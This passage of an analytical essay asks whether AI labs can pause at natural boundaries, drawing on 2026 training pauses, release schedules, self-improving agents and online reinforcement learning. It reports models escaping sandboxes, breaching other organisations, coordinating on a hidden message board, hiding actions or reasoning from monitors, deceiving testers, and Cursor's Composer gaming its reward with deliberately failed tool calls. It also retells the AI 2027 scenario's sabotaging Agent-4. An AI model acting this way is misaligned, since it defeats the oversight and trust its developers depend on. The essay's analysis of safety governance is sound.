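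OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to red-team the boundaries meant to contain them. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents tried to break out and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in a data compression tool that many other organisations use. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access.

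The pause therefore lasted at most eleven days, and somewhat less for the work that OpenAI added to it later. OpenAI set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters notes that the groups had not verified the fixes.

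### Withholding a finished model

While training was paused, OpenAI also confirmed, on September 28, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

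OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, which also matters a great deal for automated AI research. OpenAI tested the model, disliked what it found, and refused to release it, much as supporters of the argument for natural pause points would hope.

The refusal came late, though, and OpenAI kept everything it had learned while building the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited no more than two months beyond the planned date for a stronger Astra model. The version numbers don't show whether GPT-6.2 came from a new training run or from further post-training of GPT-6.1. If OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1, the cancellation gave it time to do so, and it may not have lost a model generation.

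Stopping training did not stop releases. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September 20 incident. Both were already far enough along that a halt to new training would not have delayed their release.

Anthropic's main restrictions also applied to release. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own software before models with similar skills became widespread. Anthropic's own researchers were already using the model by then, and the company's November pause on general releases did not restrict internal use either.

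### Where the stops fell

| What stopped | Trigger | Stage | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Release | Use by staff and selected organisations | Open-ended |
| Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model (before July 20) | Misbehavior in use | Internal use | Work with other models | Not disclosed |
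| OpenAI research jobs with code or internet access (July) | Hugging Face breach | Research and testing | Jobs without such access | Varied by job |
| Astra work below the new security standard (from August 7) | Test results on cyberattack skills | Development | Astra work that met the standard | Varied by job; release in early September |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models (disclosed August 18) | The breach and the Astra results | During training | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks |
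| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (disclosed August 18) | The same | Before the run | Smaller runs to gather evidence | Open-ended |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet | During training | Red-teaming, other releases | At most 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Failed safety tests | Release | Work on later models | Permanent |
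| General release of Anthropic's new advanced models (November) | Safety concerns | Release | Internal use | Open-ended |

Four of the nine stops came at a boundary, counting both the start of a training run and the release of a finished model. Three of the four were at release. Only the hold on OpenAI's largest run came before a major piece of training, and it followed a breach and a worrying test result rather than a scheduled review.

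The other five interrupted work already under way. Four followed an incident, and the fifth, the stop on some Astra work, followed tests. The August and September pauses both stopped training partway through, each after a model got out of its restricted environment.

Companies stopped when something alarmed them, which happened during a training run or internal use about as often as between models. This weakens the idea that a pause needs a natural gap between generations. It also means that nobody should expect a company to stop at every gap just because it is there. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests, OpenAI would presumably have launched it in October as planned.

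Companies made the nine stops because of breaches, unauthorised actions, deception in tests and skill at cyberattacks. None came because a model was speeding up AI research too much, though in August OpenAI did say that "rapid progress in our internal research" made its work on safeguards more urgent. AI systems could double the pace of research without any of these problems, and a monitor that looks for unauthorised access would not detect the change. The stops in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would stop because its research was going too fast.

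### How encouraging the record is

OpenAI's stops are a reason for optimism because they showed that a company can hold back a planned training run, interrupt one in progress, take a model away from its own staff, and cancel a release. In August, OpenAI made a public announcement within days of getting test results. The two training pauses took up about 25 of the 92 days from July through September, although each covered only part of the company's work. A leading developer can evidently survive interruptions of this length.

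Each failure also led to better safeguards. The agents behind the July breach had worked together for months without anyone noticing the message board they used. In September, monitoring caught the escape in 15 minutes, and OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases came out eight days later. In November, OpenAI said that any job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. That step had failed in September.

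The earliest of these stops came when OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model so it could build safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI "has done a good thing" by pausing and by describing the episode in detail. The disclosure lets other developers look for the same fault before their own models cause trouble. But OpenAI published its account only after staff had regained access, so outsiders could not influence the decision to resume.

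Mowshowitz was much less happy with the remedy. He complained that people had grown numb, expected models to be misaligned, and responded only when misalignment interfered with a planned deployment. He accepted monitoring as one layer of defence but doubted that it dealt with the underlying fault, a model's readiness to get around its instructions to finish a task. Later events give this criticism some support. GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model, but it too ignored instructions and went beyond its assigned tasks, after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its alignment training and monitoring. But OpenAI caught those faults in tests and didn't release the model, so the safeguards partly worked.

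The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI's models had already broken into other organisations' systems by the time it paused reinforcement learning in August. Reuters reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier." If he is right, the July breach was at least partly a failure of ordinary supervision, and a company shouldn't get much credit for a pause that better supervision might have made unnecessary.

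The stops were also unilateral. At a staff meeting in September, Siddiqui reports, Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, but OpenAI's pauses did not depend on one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company later described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. In the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them.

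On balance, there is good evidence that AI companies can stop, but thinner evidence that they are willing to stop before any harm has occurred. The evidence of willingness rests mainly on Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview. In each case, a test result was enough to make a company hold something back. But Astra was released within five weeks, OpenAI had released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra by November, and Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos Preview throughout.

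The same pauses would also be harder to accept if research were much faster. An 11-day pause is about an eighth as long as a 90-day training run. In the made-up example, the sixth run lasts 2.8 days, so the same pause would set the developer back almost four generations.

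## Improvement without a new model

The first premise of the argument for natural pause points is that capability gains come in separate training runs, so it matters whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from a new run or from repairs to GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers can keep improving a model gradually after pretraining, people who wait for the next generation to assess progress may find that much of the change has already happened.

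### Six ways to improve an existing model

Three of the six methods change the model's weights. The first is further reinforcement learning on new problems. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate new examples, such as experts' solutions to problems it got wrong. The third is updating the weights using feedback from people who use the model.

A developer can improve an AI system without changing the model's weights by writing a better scaffold, spending more computation on each answer or reducing the computation needed to run the model. Spending more computation allows more attempts at a problem. If a model solves a hard problem on one attempt in ten, and a program can recognize a correct solution, twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If the model needs half as much computation to run, the developer can run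 twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which on Davidson and Houlden's rough estimate would speed up research by about 23%.

| Route | What changes | Time for one cycle | Review it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further reinforcement learning | Weights | Weeks or months | A safety case at OpenAI, for frontier runs |
| Fine-tuning on fresh data | Weights | Days to months | The developer's usual tests before launch |
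| Updates from live use | Weights | Hours | Automated tests |
| Better scaffold | Software around the model | Seconds to days | None by default |
| More computation per answer | Effort spent on each task | Immediate | None by default |
| Cheaper running | Number of copies | Immediate once the method exists | None by default |

The quickest ways to improve an AI system tend to get the least scrutiny, although some company and legal rules cover large updates. A developer in a hurry would probably also start with them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that anyone trying to speed up AI would first use the improvements with the shortest delays, especially those made after training, and turn to slower ones as these ran out.

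### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will help, and nobody can prove that about most changes to a modern AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one coding agent, built around a Claude model whose weights never changed. Each iteration had four steps:

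1. The program picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few successors.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

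Over 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a form of peer review. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and it did significantly worse. So the improved agents were better at making improvements, which is the feedback an intelligence explosion needs.

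Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the first agent simple, with only two tools, so some of the thirty-point gain on SWE-bench probably came from rediscovering what human engineers already knew. The agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. In principle, an agent that can rewrite code could also rewrite its training scripts and train itself a new model, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work because of the cost.

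The experiment had very clear boundaries between versions. Each iteration ended with a new agent and a test result, so there was something to examine 80 times. Yet none of the 80 boundaries was a pause point, since the program went on to the next iteration without waiting for anyone's approval. (People did supervise the experiment, and the agents ran in a restricted environment.)

Later systems can change some of the parts that had remained fixed. Hyperagents, discussed in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). There may be no finished version of such an agent to test before the changes take effect.

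Google DeepMind announced a more practical use of the same idea in May 2025. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That would save less than a day on a 90-day run. The speedup also didn't improve the models AlphaEvolve was already using, so it could help only with training later ones.

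### Learning that lasts

Most agents forget what they learn on a task once the session ends. Continual learning is the attempt to make them keep it without losing older skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes the process with an update rule:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the agent stores outside them (such as notes, prompts and tools), and e is new experience. If the developer freezes the model, U can change only s.

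Storing lessons outside the weights takes fewer resources than changing the weights, partly because it avoids reviews. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of changing weights, along with the need for training equipment and the risk that the model forgets old skills. It tests an alternative that turns feedback into short written notes, which the agent looks up when it faces a similar task. With corrections from users, one model's success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. A developer could get that gain without starting a new safety cycle.

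Gains like this can be fragile when the tasks change. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that rewrite the prompts, memory or control code around a frozen Gemini 3.6 Flash model. The agents worked through several series of tasks, and the kind of task changed after every 50. Averaged over the series, they finished only 1.4 to 3.7 percentage points above where they had started.

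In the first 50 tasks of one series, users left out information that the agent had to ask for. A method that rewrites part of the system prompt raised success on such tasks by 15.5 points. In the next 50 tasks, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. By the end of these, the gain on the first kind of task had shrunk to 2.5 points, because every task used the same prompt and the new instructions interfered with the old ones.

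Changing the weights may work better. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that stores an agent's experience and retrains the model on it while the agent stays in use. On the task tested, the retrained model applied more of what it had learned to later cases, and forgot less, than a model that could only read its past experience. The service works behind an ordinary chat interface, so the weights could change while customers kept using the same model name. The two methods can also be combined. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use their stored experience.

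This research weakens the premise that gains come in separate training runs, though less than the term "self-evolving" agents might suggest. Agents with frozen weights improved a lot on a single kind of task but little across several. Developers who want broader gains will probably have to update the weights, and then they must decide how much testing each update needs.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

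Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already updates the weights of its Tab model from live use. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other providers give users a new model only with a named release every few months. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to send out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

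A simplified version of the reward shows how this works. The model gains 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely rose, by about 1%. Most of the improvement was in leaving out bad suggestions, which programmers will have appreciated but which hardly amounts to a leap in capability.

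Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that can carry out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, derives rewards from the users' reactions, adjusts all the weights, and releases the new checkpoint to users if it passes automated tests. Users kept the new version's edits 2.28% more often than the earlier version's and sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

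At that rate a company could release more than 400 checkpoints during one 90-day pretraining run, and 144 during a 30-day review. Each checkpoint would have to pass tests before release. But these tests check whether the new checkpoint is significantly worse than the old one, so a checkpoint that was much better at AI research would pass easily.

Frequent updates also give the model more chances to learn the wrong thing. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid losing reward by deliberately making a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder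 to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. That is probably true of tricks that annoy users, but real use gives less protection against faults that users like.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update of that kind in April 2025, without pretraining a new model. The update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024, and that each involved new post-training.

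Staff had tested several changes for this update separately, and each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability and safety, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small group of users. The test results were generally good, and the users liked the model. Some of the experts thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the test results and user feedback ahead of the experts' impressions and launched the update.

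This was a real pause point, because there was a working model to examine and people could have refused to release it. They went ahead because they gave too little weight to the evidence that turned out to be right. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Its checks for severe risks applied only to models that might be at the frontier, and staff expected this update to be fairly subtle.

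The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A developer with a saved checkpoint can undo a bad update quickly, but at Composer's pace about two dozen more checkpoints would have been released in those five days. If each had learned from conversations with the previous one, staff might also have struggled to decide which one to restore.

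OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users liked the model. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". That seems right for sycophancy, which became obvious within days because millions of people used the model. A subtle fault in a model that only a company's own researchers use might take much longer to notice.

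### A model that never finishes training

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in which training hardly ever stops. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, updates its Agent-2 model every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. By June 2027 the company has decided against new giant training runs and relies on nearly continuous reinforcement learning instead. OpenBrain still gives its models new names, but Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and becomes a different system through further training.

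People do reach a decision about whether to stop, but the training schedule doesn't prompt it. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when someone adds random noise to it, almost as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover unusually often. The safety team writes a memo asking the company to suspend Agent-4. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and after a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

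The scenario splits at the committee's vote, and in the slowdown ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions tell contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain restarts older models and builds a weaker one, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and the Chinese rival catches up within about two months.

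In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and by the end of 2027 people have lost any plausible chance of control. Two committee members changing their votes would have been enough to change the ending.

The scenario is fiction, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first because they thought it more plausible than the slowdown ending. But the story shows how people might examine a system that is always changing. OpenBrain only had to keep its saved checkpoints and pause long enough for researchers to compare the model with earlier versions and go back to one, much as they could with separate generations.

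Time is the harder problem because by the fall, Agent-4 is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It would make about four years of progress in even a month between the first warning and the vote. The shutdown also goes remarkably smoothly, whereas AI Futures' later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, starts from the idea that a model as capable and misaligned as Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight".

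### Whether the fast loops run out

Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of gains, which is a reason to doubt that quick updates could drive an explosion without new models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a fixed agent that repeatedly redesigns the scaffold it runs in. Ord writes that the agent might make some improvements but is very unlikely to take off towards infinity unless the model changes too.

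If the first redesign adds 10 points to a test score and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. A faster loop approaches that limit sooner but doesn't raise it. Such a loop fails the condition in Ord's theorem that capability must grow without bound.

The experiments with frozen models fit this argument, though they don't prove it. Chen and colleagues found small average gains that partly disappeared when the tasks changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved much more, but from a deliberately simple starting point. Its run of 80 iterations also can't show where its progress would have stopped.

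Ord's argument is weaker against further training, because that changes the underlying model. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies, then keeps only the best results and trains the model to produce results like these directly. The improved model can use the same extra computation to find still better results, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go in roughly this way. The method works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, and AI research includes a lot of coding. Davidson leaves open whether such post-training, together with lower running costs, could allow a very fast explosion without any retraining from scratch.

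It is hard to measure how much recent progress came from post-training. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is one sign that post-training can add a lot. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. The result ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But the further training on code was a kind of pretraining, and the ranking doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

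OpenAI's example of a "generational improvement" is the step from o1 to o3, two models known mainly for what they learned through reinforcement learning. The run that OpenAI paused in August 2026 because of its possible risks was also a reinforcement learning run. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures models before post-training, has recently been falling much faster, so a developer that gave up pretraining would lose an accelerating source of progress.

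The premise that gains come in separate runs is only partly true. Pretraining still produces large steps, and scaffolds alone probably can't replace them. But reinforcement learning can produce gains as large as people expect from a new generation, and developers have no technical need to stop between batches of it. If developers reported separate generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Ord suggests, outsiders could better judge whether most progress still comes from new pretrained models.

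Even a self-improvement loop that soon stops producing gains can mislead people who are deciding whether to pause. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same weights scored 20% on SWE-bench with the first scaffold and 50% with the best one. Reviewers who tested only the first agent and approved the model as too weak to be dangerous would also have approved the second agent without testing it. The features that the system discovered also helped other models, so a new model can start with the scaffolds its predecessors improved and improve them further.

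## Shorter release cycles, overlapping runs and use before release

The time between AI model releases is a poor guide to the time available for a pause. Companies release models more often than they pretrain them, start on the next model before releasing the current one, and let their own staff use new models before customers can. People outside the companies may misjudge the time available because they mostly see progress as a series of releases.

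### Release dates since 2024

The table below covers OpenAI's main releases since GPT-4o and Anthropic's since Claude Opus 3, but leaves out most smaller models. Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the months for late 2025 come from The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 as It Pushes Toward an AI Super App*. The last two OpenAI dates come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026).

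| Company | Model | Release | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 4 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 168 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 48 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1 month |
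| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | Spring 2026, then July 9, 2026 | 126 days for the two |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 75 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 14 months |
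| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (selected organisations) | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | By September 3, 2026 | Under 3 months |

In the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, OpenAI released one of the models in the table about every four months. In the next 15 months it released eight more, or one about every two months. Counting o3-mini and GPT-4.1 as well would lower the first average to two and a half months. Anthropic's intervals also shrank, although its early ones look longer than they were because the table leaves out the mid-sized Sonnet models.

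Goldstein's average of one new model every four months therefore fits OpenAI's releases up to GPT-5 but not those since. With a new model every two months, METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic would have lasted longer than the gap between releases.

OpenAI has also been retiring models sooner. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, GPT-5 for about six, and GPT-5.1 for about four, though developers could still use GPT-4o and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. Some faults appear only after months of wide use, so earlier retirement leaves less time to find them.

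### What a version number leaves out

Shorter release intervals would matter most if each release used a new pretraining run. Companies seldom make that clear, though OpenAI did describe GPT-4.5 as a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which suggests a new pretrained model but doesn't confirm it.

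A new model name doesn't always mean a new underlying model. OpenAI's o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

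A developer can also make a large change to a model without renaming it. In January 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, moving its training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. This was one of many updates to GPT-4o, none of which would appear in a count of model names.

9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reports that from GPT-5.6 onwards, the number in an OpenAI model's name identifies its "generation", while names such as Sol, Terra and Luna identify levels of capability. By that count, OpenAI went through four generations (5.6, 6, 6.1 and 6.2) in the 131 days from July 9 to November 17. The largest pretraining runs with known lengths took about 90 days, so pretraining three successors one after another at that pace would have taken about 270 days. Unless OpenAI's runs have become much shorter, some of these models share a pretrained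 base or their runs overlapped, but the dates alone don't show which.

Releases can even speed up while training is paused. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol during its September pause in training, with GPT-6.1 Sol released on September 29, according to OpenAI's product notes. Judging by launches alone, that fortnight would have looked like one of the company's busiest of the year.

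### Two models in the works at once

A company that trained one model at a time would leave many of its training chips without a large run while staff tested each model. To avoid this, it can start training the next model before the current one is finished. In a hypothetical schedule, pretraining takes three months, post-training two, and testing one, and staff start using each model during its month of testing.

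| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pretrain | pretrain | pretrain | post-train | post-train | test | public | public | public | public |
| Model B | | | | pretrain | pretrain | pretrain | post-train | post-train | test | public |

Each model takes six months to make, but a new one comes out every three months. If the company keeps to this schedule, it starts pretraining a third model in month 7, and at least one model is training every month.

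Suppose tests in month 6 show that Model A deceives its users. Most of the ways the company could respond would let much of its AI work continue.

| Decision in month 6 | What continues |
|---|---|
| Cancel the release of A | Staff use of A, and training of B, perhaps with A's help |
| Take A away from staff as well | Training of B, and research with older models |
| Stop training B | Release and use of A, and research on how to train later models |
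| Stop all training | Staff use of A, which can still write code and look for better algorithms |

Overlap also means that evidence arrives late. When the company decided to pretrain B, A had only just finished pretraining, and nobody had tested it in its final form. The full results on A come three months into B's run, so the first pretraining run that people can prevent in response is the third model's. In general, the number of runs that start before a model's results are in, including its own, is roughly the time from the start of its training to those results, divided by the time between starts. Here that is six months divided by three, or two runs. If the company started a model every two months, there would be three, so with faster releases, more runs start before the results are in, even if each model takes just as long to make and test.

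The company could avoid this by waiting for the results on A before pretraining B. It would then release a model every six months instead of every three, while a rival on the overlapping schedule would release twice as many. Few managers would choose to wait unless a rule required every company to do so.

A cheaper option is to decide whether to pause just before B's post-training. In this schedule the tests on A finish at that point, and OpenAI's September guidelines call for safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reviewers would then have the complete results on A and could examine the pretrained but unfinished B, neither of which was available when B's pretraining began. Overlap therefore moves the best-informed pause point to the middle of the next model's training, rather than removing every pause point. This works only if post-training starts late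 enough, and a pause then can't undo the pretraining that people have already paid for.

Companies don't publish schedules like this one, but dates from 2026 suggest a good deal of overlap. On August 18 OpenAI was still calling Astra an upcoming model, and it had plans for its largest reinforcement learning run. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its safety tests by September 28, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out. Unless all the work on GPT-6.1 Astra took less than four weeks, some of it must have begun before GPT-6 Astra launched. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and had built two successors by August.

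A single model's testing can also overlap with its training. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI thought that some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI may well be right, and the changes may all have been for the better, but a reviewer whose job is to rule out a dangerous ability needs to test the version that people will use, because a clean report on an earlier checkpoint doesn't cover changes made after it.

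A pause has to cover the company's whole research effort, because holding back one model does not stop work on the others. OpenAI's September pause came close to covering all of it.

### Use before release

The release date hardly matters to the feedback loop, because staff and internal agents can use a model for AI research well before it is released.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Researchers at Anthropic were using it by the time of the March poll, but ordinary customers did not get a model of this class until Fable 5 came out on June 9. The gap was at least 70 days, and probably longer, because the researchers may have started before the poll.

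The known gaps for OpenAI's models are also minimums. The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from staff was producing results in May, and on July 20, at least 50 days later, it was still available only to a limited group of staff. For Astra, 27 days passed between OpenAI's public warning on August 7 and the release on September 3, but the partial stop on internal work makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed to research in that time.

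A delay of 70 days is perhaps modest at the current pace. Suppose again that effective compute grows tenfold a year. In 70 days it grows about 1.6-fold, so the public sees models somewhat weaker than those the company has internally. If progress became ten times faster, effective compute would grow about 80-fold in the same 70 days. Legislators and outside researchers would then be judging the danger from a model that the company's staff regarded as obsolete. A company that lengthened its tests before release, even for excellent reasons, would widen this gap.

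The public version may also be less useful for AI research. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 deliberately gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, while Mythos 5 does not. This makes it harder for outsiders to use Anthropic's model in their own research loops, or to find out by testing the public version how much the model could speed up Anthropic's own work.

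### Models that may stay inside

In November the gap between internal and public models became openly disputed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report of November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests these models had been hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

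Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and give the public some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and the report has no test results that an outsider could check. But Mills had two dozen sources, and the companies' replies did not dispute their account. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Public events also fit the account. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased version of Claude.

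There is a reasonable case for keeping such a model inside the company. Fewer people can misuse it, and the company can watch everything it does and withdraw it within hours. Rivals can't copy its abilities by training their own models on its answers, or use it to speed up their research.

Anthropic replied to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. The Hugging Face breach supports the first point, because the models responsible were unreleased.

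The objection is stronger for an intelligence explosion, because withholding a model from customers may encourage its use in AI research. If a company can't sell its best model, the obvious way left to profit from it is to have it build a better one, and the chips that would have served customers are free for that work. A company with large reserves could do this for some time despite the lost sales. Internal-only use probably reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it could easily speed up automated research.

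Anthropic also told Axios that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work. Because the delay came before a major run, it is closer to a real pause point than a cancelled release would be, though the reason was again security and not the speed of research.

### Reviewing internal use

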